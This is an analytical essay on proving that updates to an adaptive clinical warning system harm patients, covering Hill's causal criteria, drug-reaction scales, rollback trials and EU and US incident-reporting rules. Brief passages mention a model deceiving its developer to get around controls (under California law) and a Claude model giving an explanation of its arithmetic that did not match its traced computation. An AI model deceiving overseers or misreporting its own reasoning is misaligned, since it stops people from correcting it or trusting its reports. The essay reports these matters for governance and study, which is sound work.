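Austin Bradford Hill was a British statistician who helped to link smoking with lung cancer. In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, he argued that the decisive practical question was whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the harm occurs. Explaining how the cause produces the harm might take a great deal of research, but he thought action did not always have to wait for the results.

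One of Hill's examples was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer. At national death rates, about one such death would have been expected. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, where less than one death was expected. Deaths from causes other than cancer were close to normal, and the extra cancers occurred only among men who worked on the chemical processes. The refinery had made changes in 1923, and no man who joined after that year developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard.

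In 1854, John Snow linked cholera to polluted water by comparing deaths among the customers of two London water companies, about thirty years before Robert Koch's work on the bacterium. Snow recorded 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied by a rival whose water was free of sewage. Doctors still prescribe medicines on evidence of their effects, without always knowing how they work. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, point out that the mechanism of some widely used drugs remains unknown, or proved to be different from what researchers first thought.

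Hill suggested nine things to consider before calling an association causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, its timing, whether more exposure brings more harm, biological plausibility, fit with known facts, experimental evidence, and analogy with similar cases. He considered none of them essential. In the hospital example, several already suggest that the updates caused the harm. Misses in the harmed group have doubled, the rise began after retraining started, and patients outside the group had no similar rise. The provider still lacks experimental evidence, but it is unusually well placed to get it because it can restore the old version.

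### What a scale can settle about a single case

Drug safety reviewers use standard scales to judge whether a medicine caused a patient's reaction. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed one with six categories. A "certain" case needs plausible timing, no other disease or drug that could explain the event, a plausible response when the patient stops the drug, and a specific, recognisable medical event. If doubt remains, the event should also return when the patient restarts the drug. A "probable" case needs reasonable timing, improvement on stopping, and no likely alternative, so a reviewer can reach that judgment without knowing how the drug causes harm. In a "possible" case, something else could equally explain the event. The other categories are "unlikely" and two for reports with too little information.

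The Naranjo scale assigns points to the answers to similar questions. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) reproduces its ten questions. A reaction scores 2 points if it appeared after the drug was given, and 2 more if it returned when the drug was restarted. It gains another 2 if there is no alternative cause, but loses 1 if there is a possible one. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 "doubtful".

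Suppose a patient in the harmed group deteriorated without an alert. The case would gain 2 points because the event followed the update and 1 because hospital records confirm it, but lose 1 because the patient's illness could have caused the deterioration on its own. The total of 2 means "possible", and almost every missed patient would get the same score. Some of the remaining questions, such as whether the drug reached toxic levels in the blood, do not apply to software.

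Many drug cases also end up as "possible", often because the reports are incomplete. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had experts score 723 reports from the FDA's database. The average score was 2.51. In 99% of cases the experts gave no points for timing, because the reports lacked treatment dates. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, often inferred the timing from context and awarded the points anyway. Hospital records can also be incomplete. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that the answer to four of the scale's ten questions was "unknown" more than 85% of the time.

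The scales help reviewers agree, but WHO-UMC accepts that the scales cannot prove a connection between a drug and a harm or measure how much the drug contributed. The provider needs to compare groups of patients to do that.

### Comparisons open to a provider

| Comparison | What the provider does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Counts misses before and after an update | Nothing else that affects misses changed at the same time |
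| Staggered release | Introduces one version at different hospitals on different dates | Other changes did not follow the same schedule |
| Group kept on the old version | Runs both versions in the same months at different hospitals | The two sets of hospitals are otherwise alike, and neither affects the other |
| Unaffected outcome | Also tracks an outcome that the system cannot influence | Any other cause of the misses would have changed that outcome too |
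| Withdrawal and reintroduction | Removes a version, then brings it back | The effect stops when the version goes, and conditions otherwise stay the same |

Before-and-after comparisons take little work, but it is easy to read too much into them. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) studied CHARTwatch, the deterioration warning system mentioned earlier, on a general medicine ward in Toronto. After the ward began using it, deaths among patients not in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted fall of 26%. Unity Health Toronto, the hospital's parent organisation, publicised that figure. But deaths also fell by an adjusted 11% on wards without the system. Compared with those wards, the reduction was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 50% fall to a 24% rise. CHARTwatch may well have saved lives, but the study can't rule out that it made no difference. A provider should be equally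 careful about blaming an update for a rise in misses that follows it.

If a system is released to sites one at a time in random order, a change in outcomes after each release is less likely to be a coincidence. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind at four South Korean hospitals, which switched one at a time over 12 months from their usual warning scores to an AI alarm. The researchers expect the first results in 2027. The trial tests a single numbered version of the software. A provider that retrained monthly would go through 12 versions, and the last hospital would start with a different product from the first. To test a single version, the provider would have to stop updating during the trial or accept a much shorter one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that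 patients may be changing during the comparison, and that the drift that prompted the retraining may have corrupted the new version.

Running both versions in the same months keeps changes in patients from distorting the comparison. It is also practical on a large scale. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without an early warning system. Assigning whole hospitals is usually better than assigning patients, since nurses who saw alerts from two versions on one ward might change how they responded to both. However, the provider would learn little about the harmed patients from a small comparison group, because five of the 40 hospitals would see only about six of them a month.

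The hospitals could also track falls, which the warning system is not meant to prevent. If a staff shortage means that nurses take fewer readings, the system will miss more patients and falls will probably rise too. If the system misses twice as many patients while falls stay level, a staff shortage is a less convincing explanation. Hill used this kind of contrast in a study of Lancashire cotton mills, where workers exposed to dust had more than three times as much respiratory illness as their colleagues but no more illness of other kinds.

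If a harm stops when a drug is withdrawn and returns when the drug is given again, that can be very persuasive evidence that the drug caused it, but WHO-UMC notes that giving a patient a suspect drug again is rarely ethical. With software, the provider can instead replay past cases through its saved versions. Balendran and colleagues recommend similar tests to reproduce an error and find the conditions in which it occurs. Replay shows what the software would have done but not how staff would have responded, and nurses who have learned to ignore alerts may keep ignoring them after the old version is restored.

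### A randomised rollback

Suppose the provider stops all updates and picks 20 hospitals at random to return to the launch version, while the other 20 keep the current one. Each half, or arm, of the trial has about 25 deteriorating patients from the harmed group every month, or 75 over three months. The launch version misses 20% of them, or about 15, and the current version misses 40%, or about 30. The standard error of the difference is

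*√(0.2 × 0.8 / 75 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 75) = 0.073*

The gap of 20 percentage points is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in 100. After one month, the provider would expect 5 misses in one group and 10 in the other. The gap would still be 20 percentage points, but that would be only 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one trial in nine.

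Results will vary around these averages, so even if the updates cause the extra misses, the trial has only about a four in five chance of a significant result (at the usual 5% level) after three months, and about a one in three chance after one month. A provider that finds no significant difference has not shown that its update is harmless. Hill complained in 1965 that researchers far too often treated the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference.

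The calculation also ignores clustering. Patients in the same hospital share staff, equipment and recording habits, so each additional patient there adds slightly less information. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of patients per hospital and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between hospitals. Here *m* is 75 / 20 = 3.75. Kim and colleagues assumed that *ρ* was 0.01 for cardiac arrests, and at that level the result stays at about 2.7 standard errors. If *ρ* were 0.1, it would fall to 2.4. Clustering would matter more if ten specialist hospitals treated the whole group, five in each arm. With *ρ* at 0.1, the result would then be only 1.8.

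Successful treatment complicates the count, as it did for the drift tests. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) show in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that such treatment also makes a model look more accurate than it is when it gives no alert. The provider can largely avoid this by comparing the number of missed patients in each arm, because staff had no alert to act on for those patients. On the counts alone, the difference between 30 misses and 15 is about 2.2 standard errors, so the evidence is weaker but still useful.

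Not every missed alert harms a patient. If staff can prevent deterioration in half of the patients they are alerted to, as in the earlier example, 15 extra misses mean seven or eight extra patients who deteriorate. A trial of this size could not reliably detect that difference, so the provider would need other evidence that alerts help patients. In the trial across 74 units, 0.55% of patients in units with the warning system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in units without it. That trial tested a different product, though, and *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes mixed findings from randomised studies of such tools.

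### When the provider can justify waiting

During the three months, hospitals that keep the current version miss about 15 patients in the harmed group whom they would have caught with the launch version. The provider can defend allowing this only if it is truly unsure of the cause and has no safer way to find it.

Replay will often be safer and faster than a trial. The provider could run both versions on the records of the 50 patients in the group who deteriorated in one month. Suppose the launch version catches ten patients whom the current version misses, and misses none whom the current version catches. If the versions were equally good, a result as lopsided as 10 to 0 would occur about once in 500 tries. That is stronger evidence than three months of the trial would give, and no patient misses an alert because of the test. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of past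 cases and a fresh set, and scoring whether the answers are correct as well as whether they changed.

A trial may still be necessary if the dispute is about something replay can't reproduce, such as whether nurses respond differently to the new version's alerts or whether the system has changed which readings they take.

A stronger argument for waiting is that returning half of the hospitals to the launch version for three months would mean about 28 more misses among patients outside the harmed group. Either choice therefore risks harm to some patients. A trial might show that the gain for other patients is smaller than it seemed, but three months would not settle that question, since the expected difference outside the group is only about 1.4 standard errors. If the provider can return only the harmed group to the launch version, other patients lose nothing and most of the argument for waiting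 no longer applies.

Hill thought the evidence required for action should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, while making people give up foods they like would take very strong evidence. By this reasoning, a provider that can easily undo an update without making anyone worse off should do so at the first serious suspicion and investigate afterwards.

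A provider that does run the trial needs a rule for stopping early. In the Korean trial, an independent board examines the results three times and must review the trial if cardiac arrests rise more than 50% above their level in the same period in earlier years. In our example, the board would need a separate limit for the harmed group, because total misses have fallen. Ethics committees in Korea waived individual consent, partly because the alarm only supplemented normal care. That argument is weaker when the provider already suspects that one version fails a known group of patients. At a minimum, those patients' doctors should know about the suspicion so they can check them more often.

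### One person's harm

Everyone could accept from the trial that the updates cause harm and still not know which patients were harmed. Of the 20 patients in the group whom the current version misses each month, the launch version would have missed about ten anyway. Without more information, the chance that any one of the 20 lost an alert because of the updates is therefore about 50%. If alerts prevent deterioration half of the time, the chance that the updates caused that patient to deteriorate is about 25%.

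Replaying the patient's own readings through the launch version can resolve the first uncertainty. If that version also issues no alert, the updates did not deprive this patient of one. If it does issue an alert, the chance that the updates caused the deterioration rises to 50%. A doctor may be able to refine that figure by examining how quickly the illness developed and whether treatment could have stopped it. The provider can also estimate how much alerts help by comparing patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be almost equally ill. Gallo and colleagues, whose study appears in the same review of machine learning tools, made this kind of comparison and estimated that fewer patients near the threshold needed an escalation in care when an alert was issued.

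The provider can therefore be fairly sure that about five patients a month deteriorate because of its updates, even if it cannot name any of them. That is enough to justify correcting the system. Compensation requires evidence that an update harmed a particular person, and a later section discusses what courts accept as proof.

### Harm from several systems together

Suppose the hospitals also use an AI tool that decides how often nurses take each patient's readings. After both products adapt, the tool orders fewer readings for some kidney patients, while the warning system needs more readings than before to recognise that they are deteriorating. The warning system misses more cases only in hospitals that use the current versions of both products. Each provider could truthfully say that its product is safe when used without the other.

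Scales for judging causation in individual cases work poorly when more than one product may have contributed to a harm. Manjhi and colleagues note that the Naranjo scale assesses one drug at a time, ignores interactions between drugs, and deducts points when something else might be responsible. A reviewer who scored two products separately could therefore mark down each because of the other. Sidhu and colleagues' paper on AI incident governance leaves open how incident reports should record what each of several interacting systems contributed.

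A trial can test the combination if the providers divide the hospitals into four groups of ten. One group keeps both current versions, one goes back to the older warning system only, one goes back to the older scheduling tool only, and one goes back to both older versions. If the harm occurs only when both current versions are used together, the miss rate will be about 40% in the first group and 20% in the other three. But showing that the two versions interact takes much more data. After three months the estimated interaction would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and the providers would need nearly 11 months to reach 2.7. They can sometimes use natural variation instead of a trial, as the study of German petrol stations did by comparing places with and without a local rival.

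The providers can correct the problem without dividing the blame. If restoring the older version of either product reduces the misses, both products are causes in Hill's practical sense, and the hospitals can start with whichever is easier to change.

### A system that has changed since the event

By the time someone investigates a death, the provider may have replaced the version involved several times. A trial of the current version says little about an earlier one unless replay shows that both treat the relevant cases alike. The provider can investigate properly only if it has saved the right evidence:

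- the readings exactly as the system received them, with times, before anyone corrected the patient's record
- the version, alert threshold and settings in use, along with any other software that supplied or altered the readings
- the score, whether an alert appeared, who saw it, what they did and what happened to the patient
- every version released to hospitals, in a form that engineers can still run
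- a record of each change, including the data used for retraining and the person who approved it

A saved model is not enough to restore an earlier version of an AI system if the software around the model has changed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that fully restoring an AI agent may also require its earlier configuration, the versions of its connected tools, and the settings that determine where it sends each request. If an update changed the agent's stored memory, engineers may also need a copy from before the update. The paper treats rollback as a procedure to test in advance, which is sensible because a provider might otherwise discover during an investigation that its old version no longer runs.

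Even with a full set of files, restoring an agent's memory will not undo actions such as sending an email or altering another company's records. Language models may also answer the same request differently each time, in which case investigators have to run the request many times on both versions and compare how often each gives the harmful answer.

A system that learns after every interaction may pass through thousands of states in a day. The provider could save a complete copy every night and log everything the system learns from in between, so that engineers can rebuild its state at a particular moment. These records would contain a great deal of personal data. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organisation has disguised or aggregated it, so access to the records needs strict limits.

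If the old version no longer exists, investigators have to rely on outcomes and whatever logs remain. They may still be able to show that misses rose during the months that version was in use, but they cannot check what it would have done if one patient's readings had been different.

### What a look inside the model can add

Finding the mechanism can still help the provider choose a repair and predict who else is at risk. Engineers might change one reading at a time in the saved records of patients the system missed. If alerts return when they replace a high kidney test result with a normal one, the model has probably learned to treat high results as a sign of stable, long-term disease. They could also retrain the model without one month's records and see whether the misses disappear. Balendran and colleagues recommend such *ablation* studies, in which engineers remove or replace one part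 at a time. They would also extend these studies to measuring devices and to how people interpret the output.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's internal calculations, and it has made progress with language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added two numbers. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model generated an explanation about carrying the one, which didn't match the calculation the researchers had traced. An investigator should therefore not accept the explanation a model generates for why it caused harm. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an investigator can't count on it to explain a particular incident.

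A mechanism's plausibility also doesn't settle whether it is correct. Hill recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd to blame typhus on vermin, although scientists later found that lice spread it. If engineers think they have found the part of a model that causes the misses, they should alter that part, replay the cases and see whether the alerts come back.

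## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Once replay or a trial suggests that the system's updates are harming patients, the provider has to decide whether to tell the authorities. Most reporting laws require a harm and a probable link to the system, not a fault, so the provider does not need to know what went wrong inside the model. But these laws are generally written for identifiable events, and in the hospital example there is only a monthly figure that looks worse than it used to.

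### The decisions a provider has to make

The European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces the amended EU rule on serious incidents, which will bind providers of high-risk AI systems once the postponed duties begin. The rule required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and accepted public comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It then planned to develop the guidance during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Latvijas Banka still describes the guidance as a draft on a page that includes the new dates from the July 2026 amendment.

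The provider first has to decide whether an incident has occurred. The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A system also malfunctions if it falls short of the performance the provider stated in its technical documentation. These definitions suit adaptive systems well because a provider can recognise a drop in accuracy without being able to explain it.

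The incident must also lead to one of the serious harms the Act lists. Under the draft, harms to health include life-threatening illness, impairment of a body function, and any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. The Commission interprets the fundamental rights category more narrowly, so a provider would have to report only breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender.

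The provider must then establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and the harm. The draft uses the ordinary test of whether the harm would have happened without the incident, and indirect causes count. For example, a system indirectly causes harm if it wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor therefore overlooks an illness that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

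The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. This exclusion could be hard to apply to emergent harm, which often arises from how people and software respond to each other. If a nurse ignores an alert after a month of false alarms, the provider might call this the nurse's error, but a regulator might reply that it was foreseeable.

The provider sends its report to the market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting duties.

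The deadline depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

The reporting deadlines are maximums, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified.

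### One incident or 191

Suppose for now that Article 73 applies in full to the hospital system. Six months after launch, the system misses 191 deteriorating patients a month. Each miss is a misclassification, and many of these patients will become dangerously ill or stay in hospital longer. If an alert would have prevented deterioration in half of them, the chance that a given miss caused the harm is about 50%, which arguably makes a causal link reasonably likely.

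On this reading, the provider would file up to 191 reports a month, compared with up to 200 a month at launch, when the system was working as promised. The authority would learn very little from these reports, and it could take the falling total as a sign that the system was getting safer.

At the other extreme, a provider could report nothing. It disclosed from the start that the system misses one patient in five, so no single miss deviates from expected performance. It also can't show that the updates harmed any particular patient, because even after replay the chance that they did is only about 50%. The hospitals are unlikely to report the problem instead, because each one sees so few of the extra misses.

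The draft's examples support a more sensible reading, in which the incident is the significant, unplanned drop in accuracy when the system's sensitivity for the group fell from 80% to 60%. The provider can use replay to show that the updates caused the extra misses, and can estimate that about five patients a month deteriorate as a result. It would then file one report describing the group, the versions involved and the estimated number of people harmed.

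Article 73 does not require the provider to name a victim. However, the definition of a serious incident refers to "the death of a person", which suggests that lawmakers had individual cases in mind, and the draft guidance has no example in which harm is visible only in aggregate data. The final guidance should include one. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count one incident or many when a failure recurs or one model harms many people. For general-purpose models, the Commission's template lets providers group similar incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

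The fall is also a malfunction if the provider promised 80% accuracy in every listed group in its documentation, but not if it promised only an average of 80%, which the system now exceeds at 80.9%. A provider can therefore reduce its exposure by promising less, although the drop in accuracy would still count as an incident.

It is harder to say when the 15 days begin. In the gradual six-month decline, the cumulative-sum chart raises an alarm in the fourth month, which suggests a problem but does not prove it. Replay might confirm the problem within days, while a randomised rollback would take three months. The draft does not explain when a provider counts as aware if evidence builds up like this.

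The safest course is for the provider to count the 15 days from the alarm and run the replay within that time. It could write this rule into its monitoring plan to avoid later disputes about the date. A provider could instead argue that it was not aware of a serious incident until the trial ended, but Article 73's reference to a reasonable likelihood and the option of sending an incomplete report both count against that.

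A provider that never checks results by group may never become aware of a harm to one group, in which case its reporting deadline would never begin. An authority would then have to show that the provider had failed in its duty to monitor, which is a different and slower case.

### Why most of Article 73 will not cover the hospital system

Article 73(10) of the EU AI Act limits reports about AI medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and serious injuries fall under EU medical device law, which has its own reporting system. The Commission's draft repeats this limit but leaves the space for an example blank.

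Whether the fall to 60% breaches fundamental rights may depend on who the patients are. If they belonged to one ethnic group, the case would resemble the draft's example of a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people because of their background. If they share a kidney disease, the provider could argue that equality law does not cover them, and that ten extra misses a month are not a large-scale interference with rights.

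Medical device law is more promising. Its definition of an incident, which the European Commission quotes in the draft, includes deterioration in a device's performance. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to report trends, and few reporting rules deal so directly with incidents in aggregate. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk.

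Even a rule that requires providers to report trends depends on which figures they track. Missed cases doubled within the group but fell slightly across all patients, so a provider that tracks only the overall figure would find no increase to report.

Similar limits apply outside medicine. If providers of listed high-risk systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73(9) again requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this to much of critical infrastructure and to credit and insurance systems run by financial firms. If a bank's adaptive scoring model rejects people from minority neighbourhoods, the AI authority should receive a report, but reports of the model's other failures may go only to a financial regulator. Anyone comparing AI incidents across sectors will therefore have to combine several registers.

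### Preserving evidence when the system alters itself

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The wording closely follows a rule in EU medical device law about altering a device or a sample from its batch. A manufacturer can set aside a faulty infusion pump until an inspector arrives, but an adaptive system that stays in use keeps changing even if nobody deliberately alters it.

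The hospital provider retrains every month, so a scheduled update will fall within a 15-day reporting period about half the time. On a literal reading, the restriction doesn't apply because a routine update is not an investigation. But the Commission's draft treats any change that could impair the assessment as an alteration that the provider must report before making it. Its examples include updating the software involved in the incident, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying logs. On that reading, a provider could break the rule by letting a scheduled update run.

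The provider can comply with this restriction and still act quickly to protect patients, because Article 73(6) requires it to inform the authority before changing the system but not to wait for permission. Restoring the launch version changes the component under suspicion, but each week of delay means two or three more missed patients in the harmed group. The provider can therefore send a short initial report in the morning and roll the system back in the afternoon. If it has also saved the current version and its records, the rollback destroys nothing an investigator would need.

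A more serious problem is that the provider may lose earlier versions of the system before anyone suspects harm. By the time the chart signals a problem in the fourth month, the provider has already replaced several versions, and a rule about future changes cannot recover them. The provider therefore has to save its versions and records automatically. Article 73(6) does not itself require this, because it concerns what the provider does once there is an incident to investigate.

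A system that learns from every patient will have changed by the time someone reports an incident. The provider could stop it from learning, which protects the evidence but removes any benefit of adaptation. Alternatively, the provider could rely on saved copies and logs and let the live system continue if it is safe enough to use. The draft supports the second option to some extent, because one of its tests is whether a change affects investigators' ability to reconstruct the events. Regulators would do better to state plainly that a complete, working copy is enough.

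Privacy rules can conflict with the need to preserve evidence. A user may delete an assistant's stored memory the day after it caused harm. Correcting a bias could also lead to evidence being destroyed, because the provider must delete the sensitive data afterward. Article 73(6) does not mention that duty. Until the Commission explains how the two provisions interact, a provider should ask the authority before deleting anything connected with an open incident.

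### What triggers a report under other laws

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Older American rules cover vehicles and medical devices, whether or not they contain adaptive AI.

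| Who must report | What triggers a report | Must there be a malfunction? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of high-risk AI systems | An incident or malfunction that leads to a listed serious harm | No | Yes |
| EU: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident; the voluntary code of practice also covers cybersecurity breaches | No | Usually, but a breach may be enough under the code |
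| California and New York: frontier developers | Injury or death after theft of or tampering with a model, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk | No | Yes, except for deception |
| United States: companies with automated vehicles | A crash of a listed kind with automated driving in use shortly before impact | No | A crash, though not always an injury |
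| United States: makers and importers of medical devices, and hospitals | A death or serious injury linked to a device; for manufacturers, also a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | Only if nobody has died or suffered serious injury | Only if there is no such malfunction |

None of these laws limits reporting to malfunctions. The American device rules come closest, because a manufacturer that knows of no death or serious injury must report only if the device failed to perform as intended. California's law, by contrast, can require a report even when nothing has broken and nobody has been hurt. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can trigger the duty if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

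California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York adopted California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version of New York's law defined safety incidents by their connection to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. Neither state's law would cover the hospital system, because it is not a frontier model.

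The vehicle rule requires the least judgment from the company reporting. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has ordered companies to report specified crashes when automated driving was in use within the 30 seconds before impact, and they do not have to decide whether the software caused the crash. This makes the rule simple to follow and check, but NHTSA also receives reports of many crashes that were somebody else's fault.

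A comparable rule for the hospital system would require a report whenever sensitivity in a listed group fell below 70%, whatever the reason. It would catch the harm that Article 73 may miss, but would also produce an occasional false alarm.

### OpenAI's reports to the EU

Even when everyone can identify an incident, they may disagree about whether the law covers it. In July 2026, an incident during an internal OpenAI test affected another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed it to the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all, and that some of them point to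 its exemption for research.

The Act's definition of a serious incident adds to the doubt. An intrusion into a company's computers might count as serious harm to property, but that is unclear if the company recovers quickly. The definition was also written for AI systems, and the European Commission relies on the code of practice and separate guidelines to apply it to models. The position is clearer for companies that have signed the code, including OpenAI. The code gives them five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

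OpenAI's later conduct does not settle what the law requires. In a different case, RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In September, OpenAI did file a report on a third incident, but The Next Web noted that nobody had explained which obligation it was filed under. The filing alone does not show that the law required it, since a company may also report because it has signed a code or wants good relations with the regulator.

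*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices in response. Regulators would probably not need to ask for the number of incidents if the reporting system were giving them a full picture.

### What 480 public incidents show about monitoring

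Public incident databases offer some evidence on whether companies detect harm themselves. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to monitoring after release, excluding cases such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes.

The researchers used automated text analysis to compare each incident with rules in the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American framework. To assess monitoring, they looked at how each incident was detected and searched the reports for related keywords. They found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of incidents. Among the incidents to which they thought Article 73 applied, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to an authority. Only 24 of the 480 incidents,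 or 5%, came to light through internal monitoring. The rest were revealed by journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits.

These numbers reflect what the public can see more than what companies do. A newspaper story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice will rarely mention the developer's monitoring plan, even if there is one. A keyword search then finds nothing, and the researchers count the incident as non-compliant. They accept that missing documentation may reflect a gap in reporting, and they list a comparison with expert judgments as future work.

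The 5% figure is particularly unreliable because of selection bias. If a company notices and fixes a problem quickly, the incident will probably never reach a public database. In the study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors detected well over half of the incidents. The two studies cover very different kinds of failure, but the contrast shows how much the result depends on the source of the data.

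In the study's most striking comparison, the researchers classed 87.5% of internally detected incidents as compliant or partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. They warn that companies with good monitoring may simply be better run. However, they also used the detection method to judge compliance, so an incident found by internal monitoring was already more likely to count as compliant. Part of the gap therefore comes from how they coded the incidents, and the very small p-value they report does not correct for this.

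These companies did not break the Act either. Article 72 could not have applied before 2 August 2026, even on the most literal reading, and the study dates from May. Many of the incidents may also have had little connection with Europe, since the researchers thought that EU data protection law applied to only 219 of them. Their percentages are best read as a measure of how rarely the public record contains evidence of monitoring. This is still useful, because an injured person or a journalist usually has only that record to rely on.

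The researchers also found that companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, mostly after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Companies can evidently withdraw a system once enough people complain. The harm in the hospital example would probably not prompt complaints, because neither the patients nor their nurses know that anything has changed.

### What the US device database leaves out

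American medical device makers have had to report harm for decades, so their reports give some idea of what a mature reporting system collects about AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied MAUDE, the FDA's public database of these reports, and matched 823 FDA-cleared AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Most of the reports concerned a handful of products. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The researchers' table attributes 776 reports, or 82%, to the four largest product categories. This does not support their statement that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports. The concentration does not show that these products are dangerous, because their makers may be unusually careful about reporting and nobody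 knows how often people used each device.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to how serious a problem is. The researchers found only two reports about a platform that lets staff monitor patients remotely, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again. Many of the 275 reports about the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, one of whom had used an expired cartridge.

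The 943 reports often lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports about other devices, only about 22% had no date and about 13% omitted the occupation. If a report has neither a date nor a version number, an investigator can't work out which version of an adaptive system was running.

The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Of the reports about AI devices, 91% were malfunctions, 9% were injuries, and two were deaths. The text of both death reports indicated that the device was not the cause. One injury report described a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst. The categories record what happened to the patient more reliably than what the device did, which makes them a reasonable basis for starting an investigation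 but a poor one for counting harms caused by AI.

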